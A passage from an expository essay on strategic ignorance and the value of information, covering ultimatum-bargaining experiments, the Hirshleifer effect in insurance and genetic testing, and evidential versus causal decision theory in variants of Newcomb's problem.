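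The results go in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. Neither the difference between 32% and 42% nor the difference between ignorant and informed proposers within the Choice treatment (42% and 60%) is statistically significant. With uncertain revelation, the second difference is larger, but it would still arise by chance about 8% of the time if responders didn't care whether the proposer knew. Conrads and Irlenbusch also report that ignorant proposers in this treatment earned €5.20 and informed ones €4.83, but part of that gap was luck in who met whom. Applying all the responders' stated decisions to the proposers' offers gives averages of about €4.91 and €4.79. In the abstract of the journal version, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013), they claim only that proposers benefit from ignorance when the payoffs are not transparent to them, and do not mention any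 benefit from choosing it.

A comparison among informed proposers gives a clearer sign that responders judge intentions. Responders rejected the unfavourable offer 31% of the time when the proposer had learned the case automatically, but 60% when she had chosen to find out, although she knew the same thing either way. A proposer who chooses to find out that an offer will hurt, and then makes it, looks worse than one who was simply told. In the Choice treatment, not looking therefore seems to have spared proposers this extra blame, without giving them the near-immunity of those who couldn't look.

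Of the 35 responders who faced an informed proposer in the conflict case, 14 accepted A, and 21 said they would have accepted it if she hadn't looked.

When the responder couldn't tell whether proposers had stayed ignorant, 4 of 32 did, compared with 23 of 95 when the responder could tell. This matches the Copenhagen result, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few proposers. Some of the four may have wanted an excuse for themselves rather than for the responder.

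### Commitment and blame

Conrads and Irlenbusch present their results as support for Schelling, but his argument about commitment does not apply to their game. The responder moves last, and €1 is better than nothing. If he cared only about money, he would accept every offer whether or not the proposer had looked, so her ignorance would not benefit her. Her ignorance helps her only because some responders will give up money to punish an offer that shows bad intentions.

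In the Copenhagen game, commitment is enough to give a first mover reason to ask for 50 after his partner refuses the information, even if he cares only about his own points and doesn't think well of his partner for refusing.

Under the commitment explanation, ignorance works just as well when everyone knows it is deliberate, as it was in every Copenhagen refusal, but under the excuse explanation it works best when it looks accidental. The Cologne rejection rates fit the excuse explanation, rising from 6% when the proposer couldn't know, to 32% when she might have tried to find out, to 42% when she had certainly declined to.

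*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* supports the explanation based on intentions, using a trading game in which buyers make offers to sellers. Sellers with high costs were more likely to accept a given offer when the buyer didn't know their costs. They seem to have forgiven unfair splits that the buyer couldn't have known were unfair.

### Choosing whether to know which game it is

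In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let both players refuse information. They showed each pair two games, only one of which the pair would play. Each player chose, individually and at no cost, whether to learn which one it was, and the other player was told of the choice before play began. The two games were both of common interest in one environment, both of conflicting interest in another, and one of each in the third.

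An invented example shows why a player might refuse in the mixed environment. Suppose these two games are equally likely:

| | Conflict game | Common-interest game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 6 each |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 4 each |
| Both defect | 3 each | 0 each |

A player who knows which game is being played defects in the first and cooperates in the second, whatever the other player does. If both players refuse to learn which game it is, each does best by cooperating, so both cooperate and average 5 each.

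If one of them openly looks, her partner can expect her to defect in the conflict game. Cooperating would then bring him 0 or 6, an average of 3, and defecting would bring him 3 or 4, an average of 3.5. He defects, and she averages 3.5 as well. If he had kept cooperating, looking would have raised her average from 5 to 5.5. The direct effect of looking is +0.5, and the strategic effect, which comes from his switch to defecting, is −2.

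Kandel and colleagues report that their subjects recognised that forgoing information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their tendency to forgo it was in line with what rational players would do. This extends the Copenhagen result to cases where people decline to learn a fact about the situation rather than the other player's move. Players in these games have reason to care about a partner's refusal both because it changes what she will do and because it may look friendly. A player who sees the refusal as kind may cooperate out of gratitude as well as self-interest, so an increase in cooperation alone doesn't distinguish the two motives.

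### Uninformed bargainers who gained or lost

Earlier experimenters usually assigned ignorance to people instead of letting them choose it. In a 1960 study by Siegel and Fouraker, a buyer and a seller bargained over price and quantity. The buyer knew what each deal was worth to both sides, while the seller knew only his own payoffs. Conrads and Irlenbusch report that the uninformed side tended to do better, though not significantly, and that a 1975 experiment by Hamner and Harnett showed a similar effect.

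Siegel and Fouraker's explanation is that the uninformed seller couldn't form realistic expectations, so he aimed higher, conceded less and held out longer. It doesn't involve commitment or blame. Holding out helps him only if the other side gives in before the bargaining fails. *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* argues that flaws in the results severely limit what anyone can infer from them, although it mainly disputes Siegel and Fouraker's separate claim that players who know only their own payoffs will settle on the efficient quantity.

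Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tried to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows. In experiments of this type, two people divide lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a chance at his or her own prize. Suppose one prize is $20 and the other is $5. When neither player knows the other's prize, most pairs split the tickets about equally, which gives one player an expected payoff of about $10 and the other about $2.50. When both know both prizes, the player with the smaller prize often asks for more than half the tickets, and often gets them. When she knew only her own prize, she couldn't see that she had a claim to more. Conrads and Irlenbusch summarize Roth and Murnighan's result as showing that informed negotiators tend to exploit uninformed ones.

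*Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, an experiment by Gehrig, Güth and Levínský, is also evidence against the idea that visible ignorance is generally an advantage. Proposers could buy information about what the responder would get if he turned the offer down. They bought too much of it, which fits Poulsen's suggestion about habit. But responders accepted more often when they could see whether the proposer had bought it, and the researchers conclude that information was worth more, to individuals and to the group, when its purchase was visible.

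The trading game with uninformed buyers also had uninformed sellers, who did badly. When sellers didn't know what the goods were worth to the buyer, buyers who valued them highly made lower offers, passing themselves off as buyers who valued them less and correctly expecting the sellers to accept. Anger at unfair offers explains both this loss and the Cologne proposers' gain. Proposers provoke less anger when they don't know that their offers are unfair. Responders who can't tell that an offer is unfair have no reason to be angry, so they get worse offers.

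## Public information that destroys insurance

In the games and experiments so far, people were mostly competing over how to divide something. Information can also harm people who only want to protect each other from bad luck.

Two farmers, Clara and Dan, work opposite sides of a valley. Rain will fall on only one side, and each side is equally likely to get it. The farmer who gets the rain will harvest 160 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest 40. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that a harvest's payoff is its natural logarithm. Doubling a harvest then helps as much as halving it hurts, so both farmers dislike risk.

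If each keeps whatever she or he grows, the expected payoff is

½ ln 160 + ½ ln 40 = ln 80

The gamble is worth the same to each farmer as a sure 80 sacks, although the average harvest is 100. If the farmers sign a contract to pool their harvests before anyone knows where the rain will fall, each is sure of 100.

If a radio station broadcasts a perfect forecast before the farmers sign, the one who is going to harvest 160 sacks has no reason to give away 60 of them, so there is no contract. Before the broadcast, each farmer therefore faces a gamble worth 80 sacks instead of a sure 100. Although the forecast is accurate and free, the prospect of it makes each of them worse off by the equivalent of 20 sacks.

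Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer. It occurs when public information arrives before people have insured each other against the risk it resolves. The effect is strategic because each farmer loses only because the other refuses to sign.

The same broadcast does no harm if it comes a day after they sign. Whoever gets the rain still owes the other farmer 60 sacks, and each ends up with 100, provided a court will enforce the contract. If the station plans to broadcast before they sign, each farmer would give up as many as 20 sacks to delay it until afterward.

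A less reliable forecast does less damage. Suppose each side of the valley has many farmers, so insurance trades at a market price. The total harvest is the same wherever the rain falls, so everyone can still insure fully, but the farmers on the side named in the forecast get better terms. Each farmer is guaranteed an amount equal to their expected harvest at the new odds.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Named side gets | Other side gets | Worth to each farmer beforehand |
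|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 112 | 88 | 99.3 |
| 80% | 136 | 64 | 93.3 |
| 90% | 148 | 52 | 87.7 |
| 100% | 160 | 40 | 80 |

### What Hirshleifer calculated

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, mainly asked whether people spend too much on finding things out. He imagined an economy of identical traders. Each has 100 units of corn this year and will have 200 next year if it is a good year, which has probability 0.6, or 80 if it is a bad year. A trader's payoff is the logarithm of this year's corn plus the logarithm of next year's.

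The traders can buy and sell claims, which are promises to deliver a unit of corn next year if the year turns out to be good, or if it turns out to be bad. Since all the traders are alike, nobody ends up trading. The prices at which nobody wants to are 0.3 units of today's corn for a good-year claim and 0.5 for a bad-year claim. Each trader's expected utility is

ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80 = 9.5370

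Now one trader secretly learns which year is coming. If the good year is coming, he sells his claim to 80 units in the bad year, which he knows to be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. He uses that corn to buy 133.3 more good-year claims, so he will have 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If the bad year is coming, he trades his good-year claims for bad-year ones and ends up with 200 units instead of 80.

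He can do better by speculating. If he knows the good year is coming, he puts everything he owns into good-year claims at 0.3 each and then makes the news public. The price rises to 0.5 and his wealth rises from 200 to 333.3, which he can spread over both years.

If everybody learns the news at once, prices change immediately and nobody can profit from the old ones. Each trader ends up with the corn they would have had anyway.

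| Who learns which year is coming | Expected utility | Same as having this much more corn in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5370 | – |
| One trader, who adjusts his own holdings | 10.2100 | 40% |
| One trader, who also speculates | 10.8830 | 96% |
| Everybody | 9.5370 | 0% |

Hirshleifer concluded that this community should pay nothing for the news. The informed trader's gains come from the other traders, so any effort he puts into learning the news early is wasted for society. Hirshleifer compared this effort to mining gold to have more money, which only raises prices.

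Public news has zero value in this paper's calculation, although people often cite the paper for the claim that such news does harm. A bad year hits every trader equally, so they have no insurance to lose.

### Traders who differ

Hirshleifer describes the loss in a later section of the paper, on how news redistributes wealth. An announcement made before any trading enriches whoever holds the right claims. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so the prospect of an announcement adds a second risk to that of a bad year. Hirshleifer argued that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

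A small change to his example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose half the traders will have 300 units in a good year and 40 in a bad one, while the other half will have 100 and 120. The averages are still 200 and 80, but the traders now have a reason to insure one another.

| Next year's corn (good year / bad year) | No news | News before trading | News after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 40 | 9.6346 | 9.5746 | 9.6346 |
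| 100 / 120 | 9.4344 | 9.3703 | 9.4344 |
| 200 / 80 (the average) | 9.5370 | 9.5370 | 9.5370 |

News before trading costs both groups the equivalent of about 3% of their corn in both years. After trading, it costs them nothing.

The last row describes a representative agent, a hypothetical person whose choices match those of the whole economy. Schlee (2001) proved in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has such an agent. The representative agent, however, is indifferent, so an economist who judges the news by that agent's welfare would miss the loss. The result typically also holds if total output is certain, as in the valley, or if some people don't mind risk.

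Hirshleifer doubted that the loss matters much in practice. He thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, in which case they have no reason to want or fear it. He worried more that people who disagree may spend too much on producing news, because each expects it to prove them right. He gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society only $5 worth of information about which horse is fastest. If several owners are each convinced their own horse will win and expect to make $90 by betting on it, they will gladly share the cost.

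The idea that information can have negative value is also older than his paper. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits it to the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze. Dionne (1987), reviewing Drèze's collected *Essays on Economic Decisions Under Uncertainty*, notes that one chapter translates a 1960 French text that describes such cases. The title of the French text included the word "paradox".

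Some evidence on timing comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Since 1994 it has routinely announced its interest-rate decisions on dates published in advance, so people who could lose from a change have time to insure against it. In January and April 2001, it cut rates well before the next scheduled meeting. Hatchondo reports a study by Banerjee and Seccia, who found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings but none before the two surprise cuts. If some of the usual trading was insurance, the surprise cuts caught people without it. But the study can't show how much of the trading was insurance rather than betting, and two surprise cuts are a small sample.

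### Who has reason to refuse

Suppose Clara is the only one who hears the forecast, and Dan doesn't suspect it. If the rain is coming to her side, she makes an excuse not to sign and keeps 160 sacks. If it is going to Dan's side, she signs and gets 100. Before she hears the forecast, this arrangement is worth about 126 sacks to her, compared with 100 if neither of them knew. Dan gets 40 in the first case and 100 in the second, which is worth about 63 to him beforehand.

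Each farmer would therefore like to hear the forecast alone, but both would vote to stop the broadcast. As in the card game, a farmer gains from knowing more only if the other doesn't suspect it.

Clara can't protect herself from the broadcast by refusing to listen, because if Dan has heard it, he will sign the contract only when the rain is going to her side. Refusing public news works only if people do it together, by voting against the broadcast or by agreeing to sign before it.

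Dan may also suspect that Clara has heard something. He then has to treat her willingness to sign as evidence that she expects a poor harvest, which means he should expect a good one. If an equal split is the only contract on offer, he still does better by signing as long as he thinks the chance that she knows is below about 49%. If he is certain that she knows, he turns her down whenever she offers, so they lose the insurance entirely, as they did after the broadcast, and each is back to a gamble worth 80.

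This is an example of adverse selection, in which one side of a deal knows more about the risk than the other, and the people most eager to trade are the worst ones to trade with. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) treats adverse selection as a separate reason why people may gather too much information. A public announcement leaves no uncertainty to insure, whereas under adverse selection the uninformed side is still uncertain and wants insurance but can't trust anyone who offers to trade.

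### Genetic testing

The same two problems arise when people can take a genetic test before buying health insurance. Suppose everyone has $100,000 and logarithmic utility, and an illness costs $90,000 to treat. One person in four carries a gene that raises the chance of the illness from 10% to 70%. Insurers sell only full cover, and competition drives the price down to the expected cost.

If nobody takes the test, everyone has a 25% chance of falling ill, pays a $22,500 premium and keeps a sure $77,500. If everyone takes it and insurers see the results, carriers pay $63,000 and the others pay $9,000. Before taking the test, a person values this gamble at only about $72,700. This is another case of the Hirshleifer effect, with the insurer in place of the other farmer.

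The result is worse if people can take the test at home and insurers can't see whether they have. At a premium of $22,500, someone who knows she isn't a carrier does better without insurance, because she has only a 10% chance of needing it. Once these people leave, insurers cover only carriers and have to charge $63,000.

| What people know | Carriers' position | Non-carriers' position | Worth to each person before the test |
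|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the test | $77,500 | $77,500 | $77,500 |
| All take it, and insurers see the results | $37,000 | $91,000 | $72,700 |
| All take it in secret | $37,000 | $79,400 (uninsured) | $65,600 |
| One person takes it in secret, and insurers don't suspect | $77,500 | $79,400 (uninsured) | $78,900 |

Everyone would be better off if nobody took the test. But if insurers believe nobody has taken it and charge $22,500, taking it secretly raises a person's expected payoff from the equivalent of $77,500 to $78,900. Everyone therefore takes it, and insurers expect them to. People's ignorance isn't stable, just as Ann's wasn't when she was alone with the card.

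If insurers can see whether someone has been tested and what the result was, a person who declines the test can still buy insurance for $22,500, because the insurer knows that she knows no more than it does. Unlike the farmers, she doesn't need anyone else's agreement, since the test concerns only her own risk. She gains about $4,800 by refusing, and the refusal is causally justified because it gets her the lower premium.

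This can change if the test helps people avoid the illness. Suppose there is a free operation that helps only carriers. If it cuts their risk from 70% to below about 58%, taking the test is worthwhile even though insurers see the result.

*Genetic testing with primary prevention and moral hazard* analyses a case in which people may decline a test but must show insurers any result they get, and can make an effort to prevent the illness. If insurers can observe the effort, people take the test only when prevention is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is very easy, they can do it without knowing their result, and if it is too hard, they won't do it even after a bad result. When insurers can't observe the effort, they offer less cover, and the test can become more valuable.

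Some people seem to refuse tests partly for this reason. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1. The test was free, but 57% declined it, and one reason against taking it was the possibility of losing health insurance. The survey can't show how many would have accepted if their insurance had been safe, since some people would rather not live with a bad result, whatever an insurer does. Quaid and Morris found similar behaviour among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease.

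The damage from adverse selection varies by market. BSI Economics, in *Gaining a better understanding of insurance markets through information asymmetries*, summarises research that finds only minor effects in car insurance but serious ones in long-term care insurance. Adverse selection alone can explain why hardly anyone sells private unemployment insurance.

### When public news is worth having

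So far, the farmers and Hirshleifer's traders could use the news only to trade. Hirshleifer also considered an economy with production. Each of his identical traders can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 more next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra will come only if the year is good or only if it is bad. Without news, everyone chooses the bad year, because corn is scarcer then and claims to it sell for more. If everyone learns that a good year is coming, they all switch, and the community has more to eat.

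Expected utility rises only slightly, from 9.5392 to 9.5467, which is equivalent to about 0.4% more corn in both years. Traders with different holdings lose much more, 3%, when they hear the news too early. A trader who learns the news in secret still gains the equivalent of about 40%. Even if he knows that a good year is coming, he goes on producing for the bad one because other people will pay more for claims to corn in the bad year, so his knowledge doesn't improve production until he shares it.

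Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, describe two opposing effects of public information. The Blackwell effect is the gain from making better decisions with better information, and the Hirshleifer effect is the loss of opportunities to share risk. Whether the information does good or harm depends on which effect is larger.

People can also use the news to protect themselves. Suppose a farmer who learns early that no rain is coming can find a job in town. If the job pays the equivalent of more than 22.5 sacks, both farmers are better off with the broadcast than with the pooling contract. Each then has a 50% chance of 160 sacks and a 50% chance of more than 62.5, which together are worth more to them than a sure 100.

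Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, study this choice in an economy where contracts can't pay out according to who was unlucky. Each person owns some capital, such as land or machinery, and doesn't know how productive it will be. If nobody finds out, people can sell their capital at the average price and buy a small share of everyone else's, which removes most of the risk. If everybody finds out, this trade stops, but people can adjust how much they work to make up for good or bad luck.

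In Gaballo and Ordoñez's model, public news is harmful if people benefit little from adjusting their work compared with trading capital, for example because it costs little to work with somebody else's capital. If someone publishes the news anyway, no individual has a reason to ignore it. Hiding the news doesn't produce the best outcome either, because people then sell too little of their capital, without taking into account that their sales help others spread their risks. Gaballo and Ordoñez suggest that a government subsidy for sales or a mutual fund could solve the problem.

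A third exception arises when the available assets don't allow people to insure against everything. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) gives an example with two traders and two independent risks. Suppose the larger risk moves 20 units of wealth from one trader to the other, and the smaller moves 10. The traders can trade two assets that insure them against most of the larger risk but none of the smaller one. They care only about the average and the variance of their wealth, and the average never changes.

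| What the traders learn before trading | Variance of each trader's wealth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 |
| Who gains from the larger risk | 400 |
| Who gains from the smaller risk | 100 |

These figures assume that each asset gains 2 in one state and loses 1 in another. Learning about the larger risk destroys the insurance they had. They could never insure against the smaller risk, so learning about it destroys no insurance, and it lets them choose their assets more precisely and remove the larger risk altogether. Gottardi and Rahi prove that if markets are incomplete enough, then in almost every economy some change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off.

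Whether better public information helps or harms people can depend on which contracts they can trade. In *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981), better information can help or harm people who can trade only futures, which commit them to a delivery whatever happens. When they can also trade options, which let the holder decide later whether to go ahead, better information almost always helps.

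Public information can also improve insurance when people disagree. In Hatchondo's model, richer people are more willing to bear risk, so they should buy shares from poorer people. But a poor person thinks many others are probably poor too, and concludes that the share price is low only because so many people need to sell. She therefore sees the shares as a bargain and keeps them. Rich people make the opposite mistake. More precise information brings everyone's opinions closer together, so the sales that would insure the poor go ahead. This gain can be larger than the loss from the Hirshleifer effect.

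Finally, the contract may be hard to enforce. Suppose that Clara and Dan face a new coin toss every year, and that no court will make the lucky farmer hand over 60 sacks. If he keeps them, the other farmer will never pool with him again. He gives up 60 sacks now for insurance later, so he hands them over only if he values each coming year at more than about 68% of the one before. If he learns that he will also be lucky next year, he must hand over sacks twice before the insurance can help him, and the threshold rises to about 82%. Advance news can therefore break up an arrangement that would have lasted without it.

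Countries face the same difficulty, since no court can force them to keep sharing income risk. *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2015) adds private information to this problem. Each country privately knows something about its own prospects and has a reason to understate its willingness to share risk. Better public data make that willingness harder to hide, so contracts can reflect what each country will accept. If the private information is precise enough, this gain outweighs the Hirshleifer effect.

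Denderski and Stoltenberg point out that public data are poorest where countries share the least risk. In the quality grades in the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes, 18 of 39 industrial countries received the top grade and none the lowest, while none of the 109 developing countries received the top grade and 30 received the lowest. When Denderski and Stoltenberg fitted their model to income and consumption data, better public information about developing countries produced gains worth up to 0.83% of consumption a year for those countries and up to 0.26% for industrial ones. These gains are model results, not measurements. Without private information in the model, the same improvement in public data would have made both groups worse off.

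## Refusing information because looking would be bad news

In the land sale and the card game, refusing information helped because it changed what somebody else did. On one well-known theory of rational choice, a person can also have reason to refuse free information when nobody will react to the refusal. In these cases, known as evidential information aversion, she refuses because looking, or what she would do after looking, would be a sign that something bad is already true.

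### Two kinds of expected value

Let K stand for a possible set of facts that the chooser can't influence, such as the contents of a locked box. Write c(K) for the probability she gives to K, and c(K | A) for the probability she gives to it supposing that she does A. V(A and K) is how much she values doing A when K is true. Adding over every possible K, the evidential expected value of an act is

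V(A) = Σ c(K | A) V(A and K)

and its causal expected value is

U(A) = Σ c(K) V(A and K)

Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), people should choose the act with the highest V. Under causal decision theory, which several philosophers developed around 1980, they should choose the act with the highest U. The formulas differ only in the probability they give to K. V measures how good the news would be if the chooser learned she had done A. U leaves out what A merely indicates about K, because doing A can't change K.

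*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a story tobacco companies once promoted, that smoking doesn't cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose a woman believes this. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and she thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she doesn't. Then V is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for not smoking, so by the evidential measure she should quit. By the causal measure she should smoke, because smoking adds 1 whatever her chance of cancer is.

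Many evidentialists reply that she would smoke too. She can already feel whether she wants a cigarette, and once she knows that, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. The two theories therefore agree. Ellery Eells developed this answer, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a case in 1960 that is harder to dismiss. A woman sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

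Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. If she values each dollar equally, the evidential expected values are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes only the opaque box. A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already filled that box or left it empty. If she thinks it is full with probability x, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000x to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, so she takes both.

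People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and they cite this as evidence that their choice is rational. Wells responds with a variant of the problem in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). An observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes, and everyone knows their own eye colour. A blue-eyed person who leaves the $1,000 behind still ends up richer than a green-eyed person who takes it. But she got the million because of her eyes, and she would have been better off taking the $1,000 too. Causal theorists think the same is true of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem.

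In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, who took both boxes, accused evidential theorists of an "irrational policy of managing the news" and said that their theory "commends the ostrich as rational". But a person who takes one box in the original problem hasn't avoided learning anything. The charge fits better when she can look inside the box first but refuses.

### Paying not to look

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, call this version Optional Newcomb. Before the woman chooses, the experimenters say they will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor has foreseen, with the same accuracy, whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. She knows she will follow evidential decision theory at both steps.

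She first works out what she would do after looking. If she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Once she has looked, her choice can't tell her anything more about the contents, so she takes both boxes in either case.

Deciding to look is therefore a sign that she will take both boxes, which is a sign that the opaque box is empty. If she looks, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and expects $990,000, less the $1 fee. She would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

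The amount depends on how good the predictor is. Wells calls a similar game Viewcomb and works out the figures for 90% accuracy there and for 60% accuracy in a later paper:

| Predictor's accuracy | Expects if she stays ignorant | Expects if she looks | Most she would pay not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 | 199,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 | 799,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 | 979,000 |

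Even a predictor who is right only slightly more than half the time, above 50.05%, is enough to make her refuse.

Her refusal can't affect the predictor's decision, which he made yesterday. It only causes her to take one box later instead of two. By the causal measure, this costs her $1,001, because she pays the fee and then leaves the $1,000 behind.

Good's proof fails here at its first step, which averages over signals. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 if she sees the money and 0 if she doesn't. But the probability that she sees the money, given that she looks, is 0.01, so the average is 10,000 rather than 990,000.

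Philosophers noticed the problem long before 2024. Wells traces versions of the game in which the player can look inside the box to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz argued in 1980 that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory. In 1990 Skyrms described an experimenter who offers a peek under the opaque box, which an evidential agent would presumably turn down. Frank Arntzenius made a similar argument in 2008, and Wells returned to it in *Evidence and Rationalization* (2020).

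### Protecting a plan from oneself

An evidentialist can defend the refusal as a sensible precaution. At the first step, the woman wants to take one box whatever it contains, but she knows that if she looks, she will take both, which is the worse choice by her present standards. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a small fee is worth paying to stop a later self from choosing badly. If the woman could bind herself to taking one box regardless, she would do that and save the dollar. Staying ignorant also leads her to take one box.

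People also avoid information for ordinary reasons. A dieter may avoid finding out what is for dessert because he expects to be tempted into a mistake. The woman, however, expects to reason correctly, by her own theory, from accurate information. Wells observes that her theory's advice is at least consistent. It recommends taking one box and not looking, since its recommendation would change if she looked.

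Wells constructed a second game, Newcomb Coin Toss, to show that this precaution can leave an evidential agent poorer even if nobody has rewarded people of a certain kind in advance. A distributor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box, and if it lands tails, he puts in a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, but paying is pointless because the box is the same either way.

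A predictor then guesses whether she will pay, and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. She can see the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is always right, her evidential expected values are as follows:

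| What she knows | Pays $3,000 for the box | Takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the light | −2,000 | 1,000 |
| The light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| The light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

An evidential agent pays $3,000 for the box whether the light is on or off. If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and he would then have turned it on only if the box held the cheque. If she takes the box free with the light on, there is one chance in three that it holds the bill. If the light is off and she takes the box free, it certainly holds the bill, while if she pays, there is one chance in three that it holds the cheque.

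She can foresee that if she looks, she will buy the box and expect to lose $2,000. If she pays $2,000 not to look, she will take the box free and expect to lose $1,000 overall, so she pays. A causal agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free and expects to gain $1,000. Since a fair coin determines the contents, both agents have the same chance of getting the cheque, and the causal agent ends up $2,000 richer on average. In Viewcomb, by contrast, evidential agents end up richer than causal ones even after paying not to look.

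Some philosophers answer that a theory shouldn't be blamed for odd results that arise only because people can't bind themselves. An evidential agent who could commit to looking and then taking the box for free would do as well as the causal agent. Wells replies that causal agents can't bind themselves either, and they do better anyway. This seems right, although someone who already accepts the evidential measure may see the loss as a consequence of being unable to commit. The predictor's accuracy makes the loss hard to avoid, because it makes the evidential agent's later choice look like evidence about a coin that has already landed.

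### Whether to defer to a better-informed self

A related argument against the refusal involves a friend who has looked in the opaque box. Whatever she saw, the friend would advise the woman to take both boxes. The woman can predict this advice without hearing it, so it seems she should follow it now. According to the textbook chapter, the friend doesn't have to exist. If the argument works, a person who knows what she would choose after looking should make the same choice without looking, and the evidential agent has no good reason to avoid being told.

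Arif Ahmed, the best-known recent defender of evidential decision theory, rejects the general principle behind this argument, that someone who would prefer A to B whatever the answer to a question should prefer A before learning the answer. His counterexample concerns a soldier who can spend his money on armour or on drink the day before a battle. If a time traveller tells him he will die, the armour is a waste of money, and if the time traveller tells him he will survive, he doesn't need it. Ahmed argues that the soldier should therefore buy the drink whichever answer he hears, but before he hears it, he should obviously buy the armour.

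A blog post about Ahmed's book, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, objects to the first half of this. Suppose the soldier learns that he will die and decides against the armour. He should then think it quite likely he will die from a blow that the armour would have stopped, so he can't be content with his decision. The post suggests people will disagree about the soldier much as they disagree about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example explains why an evidentialist doesn't defer to a better-informed friend, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who does defer.

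### Paying for a less informative light

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case in which the evidential agent can't say that she is protecting a later decision. In their example, called Torture, captors privately toss a fair coin. They will release their prisoner, John, unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails.

Before he finds out, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After heads, each light is green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time. After tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

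An evidential agent pays even though paying can't affect the coin and no later decision depends on what he sees. Paying can only make the second light uninformative, which in Blackwell's terms means garbling his own source of information.

Counting prisoners shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 prisoners like John, and the coin lands tails for exactly half of them:

| | Tortured | Red lights seen by the tortured | Red lights seen by the released | Share of red lights seen by the tortured |
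|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

If John is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light in front of him in an earlier round and forgotten. Red lights are then weaker evidence of torture. Paying now suggests that he also paid then, so it lowers his probability of torture from 90% to 86.7%. If he dreads torture as much as losing a million dollars, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to him by the evidential measure, and he will gladly pay a dollar for it.

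But the same number of prisoners are tortured in both rows. The payers have only added 90 red lights, half of them for people who will go free. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to send false warnings as well, so that each warning is less alarming. An evidential agent wouldn't buy false warnings for the future, because they wouldn't make migraines less common. But she would be pleased to learn that she had bought them in the past, and in John's situation paying now is evidence that he did.

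They consider this a stronger objection than Optional Newcomb. John has no later choice to protect, so he is paying only for better news. The case also needs no exotic predictor, only a man who expects to act the same way in the same circumstances. The tickle defence doesn't help, because what matters is whether John actually pays, and no feeling he has beforehand makes that irrelevant.

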